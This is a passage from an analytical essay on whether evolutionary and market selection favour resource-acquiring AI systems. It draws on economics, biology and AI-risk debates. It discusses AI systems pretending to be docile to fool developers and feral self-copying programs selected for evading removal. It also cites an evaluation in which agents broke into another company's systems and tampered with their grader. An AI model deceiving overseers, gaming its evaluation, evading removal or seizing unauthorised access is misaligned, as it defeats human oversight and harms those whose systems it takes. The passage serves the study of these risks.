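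The experimenters didn't reveal the payment rule to the agents or to the model that rewrote their prompts. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't plan to exploit the rule. Any adaptation had to come from how the experimenters removed agents and copied prompts.

The third condition had no payments or bankruptcy. In each round the experimenters removed two agents at random, chose parents at random and had the model rewrite the parents' prompts as before. The selection term in the Price equation is then zero on average, so a consistent trend across runs would be evidence of bias in the rewriting. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, producing 1,751 prompts in total.

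| Condition | Accuracy, first round to last | Tokens per answer, first round to last | Founding lineages surviving, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rule | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Token rule | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The two payment rules moved the populations in opposite directions. Under the accuracy rule, prompts late in the runs included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. Under the token rule, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-rule runs, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent.

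The token rule selected for short answers, which made agents less accurate even though the rule didn't penalise accuracy. Across all the agents, those that wrote more tokens tended to get more answers right, with a correlation of 0.82. At 160 tokens an answer, the average agent still lost 60 units per round, so selection had not yet produced agents that could support themselves.

The condition without selection is the most relevant to the measure objection. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points there, slightly more than it fell under the token rule. If there were no real trend, a result at least this extreme would occur about 4% of the time (p = 0.039), which many researchers would count as significant. But Pilgrim and colleagues ran 12 tests, which raised the chance of a false positive. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.117, so they don't treat the rise as significant. They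 also say they can't rule out some bias in the rewriting. Ten runs are too few to conclude that there was none, and a language model may well tend to make prompts more elaborate when asked for variation.

Part of the rise from 37% to 94% under the accuracy rule might therefore come from the rewriting. Selection must explain some of it, because final accuracy was significantly higher than in the condition without selection (p = 0.041 after correction). Subtracting 29 points doesn't give selection's exact contribution, because the experimenters replaced two agents per round without selection but only 0.74 on average under the accuracy rule, where rewriting therefore had fewer opportunities to have an effect. The increase in tokens under the accuracy rule was not significantly different from the increase without selection, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't attribute it to selection.

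The comparison is cleaner for the token rule, under which the experimenters replaced 1.99 agents per round. Final accuracy was 10%, compared with 67% without selection. If the rewriting did favour longer and more careful answers, selection overcame that tendency. This supports the defenders of selection arguments, at least for a trait that the rewriting could easily produce and that directly affected survival.

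An earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes shows why the condition without selection is useful. As Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, agents played a game in which they could donate to each other, and new agents received advice from the most successful half of the previous generation. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those based on GPT-4o and didn't reliably increase among those based on Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that their design couldn't rule out bias in how strategies changed between generations. The results may therefore reflect differences in the variants each model produced rather than in how each responded to selection.

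Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of problem, and adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot. Their agents couldn't trade, communicate or obtain anything except payments. The experiment therefore demonstrates selection among AI agents and provides a way to look for variation bias, but it isn't evidence that acquisitive variants arise or spread.

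### Observing and changing the distribution

A developer could use the same method to estimate how often acquisitive variants arise, by rewriting prompts or fine-tuning models in the usual way, keeping every result regardless of how well it performs, and testing each one for acquisitive behaviour. The estimate would apply only to that process, and it would miss systems that behave well only during tests. Rare variants would also be hard to rule out. If 1,000 new variants include no acquisitive ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million.

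Someone could try to repair the theorems in a similar way, by surveying the goals that trained systems have and weighting reward functions accordingly. But researchers would then have to establish that each system has a goal and identify it, whereas a selection argument only requires them to record what systems do and how many successors they leave. The repaired theorem would also no longer be about most goals, because its conclusion would depend on the survey instead of the orbits.

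Biologists have gone further and changed the distribution of variation experimentally. Cano and colleagues describe an experiment by Horton and colleagues on two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that had lost the ability to move. One strain adapted through the same mutation more than 95% of the time, while the other used mutations in many different genes. The cause was a hotspot, a stretch of DNA in which that mutation arises unusually often. When the researchers removed the hotspot from the first strain and built it into the second, the strains swapped patterns. The edits didn't change the encoded protein, so the difference came from how often the mutation arose.

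Changing the supply of variants can have unwanted effects too. In most *E. coli* bacteria, about 54% of single-letter mutations are transitions and the rest are transversions. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, engineered strains that ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, strains biased towards the normally rare mutations had access to more beneficial ones, while strains that exaggerated the usual bias had up to ten times fewer. This is presumably because the usual kinds of mutation had already had longer to supply their benefits. An AI developer who changes a training method to avoid one acquisitive variant might similarly get advantageous variants that the old method rarely produced, and some of those could also be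 acquisitive.

Even so, developers have some control over the distribution of variation. They decide which instructions to use when rewriting prompts, which data to train on and which copies to retrain. In the retraining example, they could eliminate expansionist systems by raising $u$ from 5% to 10%, but they cannot change the number of reward functions in an orbit.

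## Whether selection arguments assume optimality after all

The variants in the replicator model multiply at different rates, and none of them is an optimal agent. But people often describe natural selection as finding the best design and discarding the rest. A forecast that relies on this description does assume optimality, because it treats the surviving variants as optimal.

### Three claims about optimality

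Three claims are easy to confuse. Individual optimality is the claim that each agent chooses the best available action for its goals, as the original power-seeking theorems assume. As-if optimality is the claim that the agents that survive selection behave as though they chose this way, whether or not they do. Fittest equilibrium is the claim that the population settles into a state where only the fittest possible variant remains.

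A selection argument about resources needs none of these. If acquisitive variants multiply by $f$ in a given period and all others by $g$, the acquisitive share $p$ changes by

$$\Delta p=\frac{p(1-p)(f-g)}{pf+(1-p)g}$$

This is positive whenever both types exist and $f$ is larger than $g$, regardless of how well either type does in absolute terms. The share rises just as fast with factors of 0.6 and 0.55, when both types are dying out, as with 1.2 and 1.1.

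Turner and Tadepalli had to replace optimality with the assumption of retargetability. A selection argument needs no substitute for optimality, as long as its proponents claim no more than this formula supports. Economists have been arguing about stronger claims from selection since the 1950s.

### Firms that survive without maximising profits

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profits, and critics objected that managers have neither the information nor the tools to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, tried to show that economists could do without the assumption. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible outcomes, so "maximise profits" doesn't tell a manager what to do. But profitable firms still survive and loss-making ones disappear, however their managers make decisions.

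He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be travelling later, although none of them chose wisely. If someone moved the stations to another road, the pattern of travel would change without any traveller changing route.

The prediction depends on which road has petrol and on somebody having taken that road. Alchian made the second condition explicit by arguing that how common a type of behaviour becomes depends on both the probability that someone tries it and the probability that it survives once tried. He compared the first probability to mutation, and it raises the same questions about the supply of variants as the distribution of variation does.

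Alchian also argued that survival requires only positive profits, which firms earn by being better than their actual competitors. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf".

Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that a business whose behaviour happens to be consistent with maximising returns will prosper and expand, while other businesses will tend to lose resources (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2008, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*). He concluded that economists could accept as-if optimality, the hypothesis that firms behave as if they maximise profits, largely because it summarises the conditions for survival. Econlib attributes a similar view to Alchian, that the surviving firms are those whose managers came close to maximising profits, by luck or design. But Alchian warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far"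 in arguing that firms' responses to change will converge on the best one.

Friedman's conclusion doesn't follow from Alchian's premises. If no firm maximises profits, selection can't favour one that does. Even if a maximiser exists, some mechanism must make more profitable firms grow faster. The economist Sidney Winter began examining this problem in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). According to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), he and later Richard Nelson studied firms that grow by reinvesting their earnings. In Nelson and Winter's model, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, so the same kind of firm is always fittest, and Friedman's conclusion holds.

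Nelson and Winter saw that this might not extend to a whole economy, because the most profitable way to run a firm may depend on market conditions, which change as firms grow. Blume and Easley confirmed the problem in 2002 with a model in which prices respond to firms' growth. If the model economy reaches equilibrium, only profit maximisers remain, so selection produces as-if optimality. But the economy may never reach equilibrium, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones in the meantime.

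Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that if selection is the reason for believing that firms maximise profits, economists should model the selection and not assume its supposed result. Likewise, anyone who expects acquisitive AI systems to spread because they grow faster should model the growth, without assuming that the survivors will be ideal acquirers of resources.

### Which traders keep their wealth

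Economists have studied selection among investors in more detail. The market selection hypothesis is that markets move wealth towards rational decision-makers. In economists' models of this, a trader's share of total wealth plays the role of a variant's share of the population. These shares change because traders' wealth compounds at different rates, not because traders reproduce.

Blume and Easley proved an early version in 1992, which Sandroni (2000) summarises in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* If all traders have the same rule for saving, those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's outcomes will eventually hold all the wealth. But if no trader does this, the traders who prosper most aren't necessarily those who predict most accurately. A perfectly rational trader whose aversion to risk differs from a log maximiser's can also lose everything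 to someone whose behaviour no rational trader would choose.

Sandroni, and later Blume and Easley (2006) in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, obtained a stronger result by letting traders decide how much to save. They assume complete markets, in which traders can bet on or insure against every possible event. Blume and Easley also assume that the total supply of goods stays within fixed limits. Each trader maximises expected utility, given their beliefs and a discount factor $\beta$, the weight placed on utility one period from now relative to utility today.

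The result is easiest to state when each period's event is an independent draw from the same probabilities. Let $\rho_k$ be the true probability of event $k$ and $\rho_k^i$ the probability that trader $i$ assigns to it. The trader's survival index is

$$s_i=\ln\beta_i-\sum_k\rho_k\ln\frac{\rho_k}{\rho_k^i}$$

The sum measures the error in the trader's beliefs and equals zero when they are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market will vanish, meaning their consumption shrinks towards zero. The index doesn't include attitudes to risk.

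Suppose two traders have identical beliefs but discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95, and both have logarithmic utility. Such a trader reinvests a fraction $\beta$ of their wealth each period and consumes the rest. Because the traders have the same beliefs, they hold the same investments and earn the same return, so the more patient trader's wealth grows by a factor of 0.96/0.95 relative to the other's. If the patient trader starts with 1% of the wealth, they reach half after

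$$t=\frac{\ln 99}{\ln(0.96/0.95)}\approx 439\ \text{periods}$$

If a period is a year, this takes more than four centuries. The calculation is the same as the earlier replicator one, with a growth advantage of about 0.0105 per period. Both traders have chosen the best plan given their own preferences, so the patient trader wins because it consumes less, not because it is more rational.

Patience can also compensate for mistakes. Suppose an event has a true probability of 50%. The less patient trader believes this, but the more patient one believes it is 55%. The mistake lowers the patient trader's index by about 0.005, but patience raises it by 0.0105. The patient trader therefore ends up with all the wealth, and the market price settles at the wrong probability. The patient trader would also end up with all the wealth with any other estimate from 50% to about 57%.

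Friedman's argument fits best when all traders have the same discount factor and some have correct beliefs, because only those with correct beliefs then survive. If nobody is right, the trader who is least wrong ends up with nearly all the wealth. Suppose an event has a 50% probability and two equally patient traders estimate it at 41% and 58%. If they start with equal wealth and have logarithmic utility, the market price is the average of their estimates, 49.5%. The second trader is slightly more accurate, so over time the price moves to 58%, which is a worse prediction. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that selecting the most accurate agent removes the accuracy that comes from balancing opposite biases.

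These theorems assume that every trader already maximises expected utility, rather than deriving this from selection, and then show which beliefs and discount factors survive. They also depend on total goods being limited. In an economy that grows quickly enough, the shape of traders' utility functions also matters, and a trader with a lower index can take over. The supply of computing power for AI has been growing quickly, so even the complete-markets result would be an unsafe guide to which AI systems survive.

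### When nobody can bet against a mistake

If markets are incomplete, selection can favour a trader because of a mistake. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley construct an example with a single asset that always doubles the money invested in it. Two traders start with equal wealth and the same preferences. One knows the return, while the other always expects the asset to triple his money.

With the preferences in the example, the accurate trader saves a quarter of her wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths of his. They earn the same return, so the ratio of his wealth to hers grows by half every period. After ten periods, she has less than 2% of their combined wealth.

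Her choices are optimal given her preferences, but she loses ground because no security pays out only if the asset doubles, so she can't profit from the optimist's error. In a similar economy with such securities, he would vanish. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that the hypothesis can fail.

An AI agent that overestimates the value of computing power could outgrow an accurate one in the same way. It would keep buying more, and its rivals might have no way to profit from its mistake. The spread of this acquisitive variant would support the selection argument, but it would also be a counterexample to as-if optimality, because the variant would be spreading as a result of poor judgement.

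### Conduct that is worse for the individual

Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo published a model in 2011 in which selection favours behaviour that isn't optimal for the individual. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* starts from this model. Suppose, for example, that animals can nest in a valley or on a ridge. In 75% of generations, the weather suits the valley, and every animal that nests there has three offspring while those on the ridge have none. In the other 25%, the outcomes are reversed. The animals reproduce asexually and can't predict the weather.

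An individual maximizes its expected number of offspring by always choosing the valley, where it can expect 2.25, compared with 0.75 on the ridge. But if a whole lineage does this, the first bad generation kills it. Its chance of surviving ten generations is about 6%.

Now suppose that each animal inherits a tendency to choose the valley with probability $f$. In a large lineage, a fraction $f$ nests in the valley, so the lineage multiplies by $3f$ in valley generations and $3(1-f)$ in ridge generations. Its typical growth factor over a long period is

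$$3\,f^{0.75}(1-f)^{0.25}$$

| Chance of choosing the valley | Average offspring per animal | Typical growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| 90% | 2.10 | 1.56 |
| 99% | 2.24 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 0 (the lineage dies out) |

The lineage that grows fastest matches its choices to the probabilities, 75 to 25. A quarter of its members choose the option that is worse for them as individuals, which keeps the lineage alive. The 99% lineage shrinks over time even though its members have more offspring on average than those of the 75% lineage.

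This result requires all members of a lineage to face the same weather. If each animal's luck were independent, a large lineage that always chose the valley would grow by a factor of about 2.25 per generation, and selection would favour it. Copies of one AI model may be more like the animals that share their weather, because they have the same weights and often the same infrastructure. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* notes that this makes them vulnerable to common failures. Suppose seizing extra resources benefits an agent in most periods but occasionally leads an operator to withdraw every copy that did it. Seizing them might be the right choice given the agent's goals, but a lineage whose copies all did so would still disappear.

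Firms can have a similar problem. Blume and Easley report that Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximises its expected dividends keeps only a limited reserve. A run of losses will almost certainly use up that reserve eventually, and the firm will fail. Other policies give a firm some chance of lasting indefinitely. If new firms try enough different policies, after a long time almost none of the survivors will be firms that maximise expected dividends.

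So a selection argument must show more than that acquiring resources is an agent's best move, because whether it is the best move doesn't determine whether the variant grows faster than its rivals in the long run.

### Luck among survivors

Drift is change in a population's make-up caused by chance rather than differences in fitness. It explains why most founding lineages died out in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment with prompts even in the condition without selection.

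When fitness does differ, drift can still reverse the expected result in a small population. A standard approximation from population genetics gives the chance that a single copy of a variant will take over a population of constant size in which each generation replaces the previous one. In a population of 20, the chance is about 11% for a variant that multiplies 5% faster than its rivals and about 1.6% for one that multiplies 5% more slowly. In a population of 1,000, the chances are about 9.5% and practically zero, respectively.

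Whether this matters for AI depends on whether one counts the running copies of a model or the companies that decide which frontier models to develop further. There may be millions of copies, but there are only a few such companies. A trait could therefore spread through most of the world's AI systems because one company succeeded for reasons unrelated to the trait.

Chance also makes it difficult to infer fitness from survival. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. Someone who looked only at those pairs might attribute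 the leaders' success to skill, although it was due to chance.

Markets can produce equally misleading winners. Suppose two equally patient traders bet on a fair coin. One thinks the probability of heads is 60%, and the other thinks it is 40%. Their errors are the same size, so neither has an advantage. If both have logarithmic utility, each head multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. If they start with equal wealth and 100 tosses produce an unremarkable 55 heads, the first trader ends up with about 98% of the wealth. Blume and Easley's analysis implies that each trader will repeatedly come close to owning everything.

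An Evonomics essay criticises Friedman on related grounds, for assuming that selection had produced near-maximisers without considering explanations other than adaptation. The same criticism would apply to anyone who saw that most successful AI products were acquisitive and concluded that acquisitiveness had made them successful. That conclusion might be right, but testing it would require comparing those products with the ones that failed.

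### When fitness depends on what is common

Selection is frequency-dependent when a variant's fitness depends on how common it or its rivals are. A variant can then spread while making the whole population worse off.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading* finds this kind of problem in a simulated stock market. Traders can forecast prices with technical rules, which are based on patterns in past prices, or with fundamental rules, which are based on what a stock is worth. Each trader earns more by using technical rules, whatever the others do. But if everyone uses them, everyone earns less than if nobody did, because technical trading destabilises prices and makes all forecasts less accurate.

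Acquisitive AI systems could have a similar effect on one another if they drove up the price of computing power or provoked restrictions on all AI systems. To use invented numbers, suppose that when acquisitive systems have a share $p$, they multiply by $1.15-0.20p$ per period and restrained ones by $1.10-0.20p$. Acquisitive systems always grow faster, so their share keeps rising. But the average growth factor is

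$$\bar w=1.10-0.15p$$

which falls from 1.10 when nobody is acquisitive to 0.95 when everyone is. Once the acquisitive share passes two-thirds, the whole population starts to shrink.

The Price equation shows how selection can produce this result. If the trait in the equation is fitness itself, the equation becomes

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar w=\operatorname{Var}(w)+\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta w)$$

The variance can't be negative, so if each type's fitness stays constant and its copies are faithful, selection never lowers average fitness. But here each type's fitness falls as acquisitive systems spread. At a share of 50%, the variance contributes +0.000625 and the fall in fitness contributes −0.0025, so average fitness goes down. The belief that selection improves a population therefore assumes that the environment doesn't get worse as the fitter types multiply.

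Frequency dependence can also stop a variant from taking over. An agent that takes unguarded resources may do well while such agents are rare, then lose its advantage as they become common and owners start guarding the resources or rivals take them first. The population would then settle at a mixture of acquisitive and restrained systems. If there are three variants and each beats one of the others and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, the population can instead cycle without reaching an equilibrium.

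### A direction of change

A selection argument can therefore support the claim that the share of acquisitive systems tends to rise without assuming optimality, as long as acquisitive variants multiply faster than the rest, the population is large enough for drift to be minor, and developers don't remove the trait from copies faster than selection spreads it. This claim is about the direction of change under present conditions, so it doesn't imply that acquisitive systems will eventually replace all others or become as good as possible at acquiring resources.

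Anyone predicting an end state has to show that the advantage will last as the population changes. The earlier forecast of a rise from 1% to 65% in five years assumed a constant growth advantage. Suppose instead that the advantage shrinks steadily as acquisitive agents become more common and disappears when they reach 40% of the population. Their share would then be about 29% after five years and would never pass 40%. At a share of 1%, the advantage would be only 2.5% smaller than in the original forecast, so it would be hard to tell the two cases apart using early data.

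## Whether selection favours resource acquisition in most environments

In the growth calculations so far, acquisitive variants spread because they were assigned an invented, faster growth rate. Defending that rate without studying any particular market, by claiming that extra resources help a system spread in most environments, faces the same counting objection as the theorems, because it counts environments just as they count goals.

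### Counting environments

Suppose one variant of an AI agent hoards computing power, another hoards money, and a third takes only what its task requires. Each environment gives the three variants monthly growth factors of 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, a hoarder grows fastest. This has the same structure as the hallway example, with variants instead of rooms and growth factors instead of rewards.

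The majority depends on how we list the possibilities, as it did with the robot's charging docks. If we split the restrained variant into one that asks permission and one that works within a fixed budget, and add a fourth growth factor, a hoarder grows fastest in only 12 of the 24 orders.

Even a reliable count of the environments that favour acquisition could mislead about whether acquisitive variants spread. Suppose a market passes through ten sets of conditions, spending one period in each. Acquisitive variants have a growth advantage of 0.02 in nine of them and a disadvantage of 0.25 in the tenth. Selection favours acquisition in 90% of environments, but the total advantage over the cycle is −0.07, so acquisitive variants gradually decline. If the ten sets of conditions were separate markets operating side by side, acquisitive variants would instead take over nine of them.

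Measuring growth rates in actual markets would avoid these problems but make the argument less general, because evidence about customer-service agents may not apply to military systems or to programs that copy themselves across the internet.

### When the claim is true by definition

If fitness means growth in resources, then selection favours gaining resources by definition, and the claim predicts nothing. Gallow made the same complaint about some definitions of power.

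This can happen by accident, through the choice of what to count. Suppose one variant runs 1,000 small copies on one processor each, and another runs 100 large copies on 20 processors each. The second variant makes up 9% of the copies but uses 67% of the processors. If it then doubles its processors per copy, its size doubles when measured in processors but stays the same when measured in copies.

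*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, uses the second kind of measure. They define an AI instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, and treat a larger model as several instances. This is a sensible way to compare models of different sizes, but it means that any lineage that gains computing power grows by definition. The paper's model therefore can't be evidence that gaining computing power helps a lineage grow.

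The claim is informative if it concerns a disposition to seek resources, which we can measure separately from growth. A translation program might run on a large share of the world's processors because people like it, without ever trying to obtain any. Another program might constantly try to obtain processors but disappear because its owners withdraw it. To find out whether selection favours the disposition, we would have to test systems for it before release, then check whether those that have it leave more successors.

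### Domesticated and feral evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. But they argue that Hendrycks uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI systems undergo natural selection, then relies on a narrower one, selection without any intelligent guidance, to predict how they will behave. Lewontin's conditions apply both to wild animals competing for food and to dogs whose owners decide which may breed, whereas the generalisation that natural selection produces selfish creatures comes mainly from wild animals.

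The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space helps explain the difference between textbook and marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. Each evolving population has a position in this space along several dimensions, including how faithful the copying is, how smoothly fitness changes when an individual changes slightly, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. Empires are a marginal case because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and so are most computer viruses, which reproduce without varying.

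Boudry and Friederich expect AI to be a marginal case in several respects. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent mix. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch, whereas animals mostly change in small steps. Most importantly, people with some understanding of the results decide which variants to produce and which to keep.

This weakens inferences from animals to AI, but it doesn't invalidate the growth calculations. If companies copy an acquisitive feature from their rivals, the feature can spread through the market no matter how tangled the ancestry of their products becomes. The calculations require the feature to spread faster, which can still happen in a marginal case.

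The argument from domestication is stronger, because it concerns the direction of selection. In Boudry and Friederich's sense, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it becomes feral if it escapes that control. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and if a dog attacks someone, people often kill it or prevent it from breeding. AI systems are in a similar position, since developers decide which models to build and release. For example, OpenAI developed GPT-5, which did not evolve from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild.

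Domesticated evolution favours the traits breeders want, so domesticated animals or AI systems aren't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs for fighting, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Hendrycks would reply that competition forces breeders to choose traits they don't want. Boudry and Friederich counter that aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards. Competition can therefore favour safety if customers demand it and regulators and courts punish failures.

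They admit that AI differs from these technologies in two ways, but they don't think either would make selection favour selfishness. AI has so many uses that regulators may not anticipate every way it can fail, and engineers don't fully understand how the systems work. Breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous, but this didn't make their choices blind.

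The aviation example is less reassuring for resource acquisition than for safety in general. Passengers have a reason to avoid a dangerous airline, because they would be on the plane if it crashed. An AI agent that takes money or computing power from strangers may benefit the customer who chose it. Customers would then have a reason to avoid such agents only if they were legally liable for the harm.

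An AI system can also acquire resources without being selfish. Boudry and Friederich call a self-aware AI system selfish if its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, is an unconditional goal, whatever its designers want. Suppose an investment firm runs 100 trading agents, copies the ten that make the most money each month and deletes the rest. The firm controls reproduction completely, and every agent may hand over its profits and accept deletion. The firm still selects for agents that are good at acquiring resources. Domestication could therefore prevent AI systems from keeping resources for themselves without preventing them from gathering a great deal for their owners.

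A selfish system that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. A truly Darwinian explanation would require systems to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They are right that a tendency to deceive developers can't explain how selfishness first arose. But variation can supply the first selfish system, just as mutation supplies new traits in animals, so the explanation need not be circular. Whether the trait then spreads depends on how often it arises and how often developers catch it.

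### Selection for usefulness

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, bases a related argument on the nature of living things. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself, and it dies if it runs out of food or oxygen. Natural selection has therefore given organisms internal mechanisms that select behaviour in its place. An animal that spits out bitter berries, for example, avoids being poisoned. These mechanisms also drive organisms to seek resources and to keep rivals from getting them.

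AI systems have no comparable history. Heylighen argues that if a data centre lost power, the AI would stop and do nothing to restore the supply. People select AI systems for usefulness, which he regards as the opposite of selfishness. He expects this to make the systems submissive, and worries more about chatbots that flatter users and confirm their delusions than about ones that try to dominate humanity.

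Heylighen is probably right that an AI system has no inherited drive to acquire resources. But he also describes reinforcement learning as an efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution, in which successful responses become more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. If developers reward an agent for finishing long tasks, and agents with more computing power finish more of them, training could give the agent a habit of obtaining computing power. The habit would be a proxy for usefulness, just as a dislike of bitterness is a proxy for avoiding poison.

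His example of the power failure also fits a chatbot better than an agent that can act on other machines. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The intrusion shows that systems developed to be useful can gain access to resources that nobody intended them to have. It isn't evidence that selection had made the agents selfish, since nobody had bred them through generations of unsupervised competition.

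### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried about evolution. Their paper *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, discusses "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control. This distinction is close to the one between domesticated and feral evolution.

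Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees with Müller and colleagues that unsupervised evolution would be dangerous, but disagrees with them about how near it is. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites an agent's code to produce a new version. The system tests each new version and keeps an archive from which it picks future parents. Müller and colleagues regard such techniques as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry considers the system domesticated evolution, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.

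Tierra is a clearer example of an ecosystem. In this simulation, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody selects among them, though the experimenters keep them confined. Parasites, deception and evolutionary arms races have appeared there.

A program in such an environment must acquire some resources, because it needs memory and processing time to copy itself. But the program that acquires the most won't necessarily spread fastest. A self-copying program on the internet that used all of a computer's processing power might alert the owner, while one that used 1% might survive for years.

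Most commercial AI falls between the two scenarios. In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that domestication assumes centralised control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and different people then select for different traits. A developer may select for docility, a platform for whatever holds users' attention, and a criminal for the ability to break into computers.

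Boudry replies that selection by many different people is still breeding. Medieval farmers developed crops and dogs through countless separate decisions, and different people bred dogs for many different traits. He argues that varied preferences make it less likely that AI systems will all evolve towards selfishness. This is a good reply to a prediction about AI systems in general, but if even one large group of users rewards acquisition, acquisitive systems can spread within that group, and some might then spread beyond it.

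People can also lose control of a domesticated population. The biological review *Getting Back to Nature* says that domestication is "not always a one-way process", although it can leave animals and plants less able to thrive in the wild. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control.

If AI systems did become feral, attempts to remove them could select for resistance. Suppose one in 1,000 self-copying programs is hard to detect. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary programs but only 90% of the hard-to-detect ones, and the survivors then multiply equally fast. The odds that a program is hard to detect rise tenfold with each clean-up, so after three clean-ups about half the programs are. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance. Boudry accepts the comparison but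 expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

In both cases, selection favours avoiding removal. Whether it also favours acquiring resources depends on whether extra resources make a program easier or harder to find.

### Traits that breeders don't see

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that even controlled breeding can go wrong because, as AI systems become more complex, people will increasingly have to judge them by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

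An agent that seizes resources in one task out of 100,000 would have about a 90% chance of completing a 10,000-task test without doing so. If customers then gave it ten million tasks a day, it would seize resources in about 100 of them.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that breeders may be able to judge only outward behaviour, but replies that this was true of all breeding until recently. The comparison supports him on common traits, since a breeder soon notices a dog that often bites. It is less reassuring about rare traits, because an AI system, unlike a dog, can act in millions of places at once.

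But a rare failure that escapes testing doesn't necessarily spread. Hidden resource acquisition becomes more common through selection only if it improves something breeders reward, or tends to occur alongside another trait that does.

The Price equation can express this condition. Let $x$ be the score that breeders look at, such as profit or speed, and let $z$ be the tendency to acquire resources. If the number of successors is $w=a+bx$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $b$ is positive, then the selection term is

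$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)=b\,\operatorname{Cov}(x,z)$$

Breeders who never think about acquisition will therefore still select for it if higher-scoring agents tend to be more acquisitive, and against it if they tend to be less so. Pilgrim and colleagues produced a similar link between score and accuracy when they rewarded short answers and got less accurate agents.

Punishment can make selection disfavour acquisitive agents. Suppose an acquisitive agent earns its owner an extra 20 a month, but costs the owner 200 whenever someone notices it taking something without permission. Acquisitive agents then score higher on average than other agents only if people notice in fewer than 10% of months. So whether selection favours acquisition depends on how good people are at detecting it, as well as on how much they dislike it.

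In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the same journal, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking each AI deployment for five features: the ability to create new instances, lasting inheritance of things like prompts and memories, a source of variation, a selection pressure, and access to an outside environment such as cloud computers. They would also require developers of high-impact systems to record the ancestry of prompts, tools and models. The five features would help identify where selection can operate, but not whether it favours acquisition. Finding that out would require combining the ancestry records with tests of how acquisitive each version was.

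### When selection favours helping people

In Lo and Zhao's model, the direction of selection follows from how people treat AI systems. Each instance is either aligned, using a fraction $c$ of its resources on a service to humans, or self-directed, using everything on its own replication. Each lineage inherits a probability of choosing the aligned behaviour.

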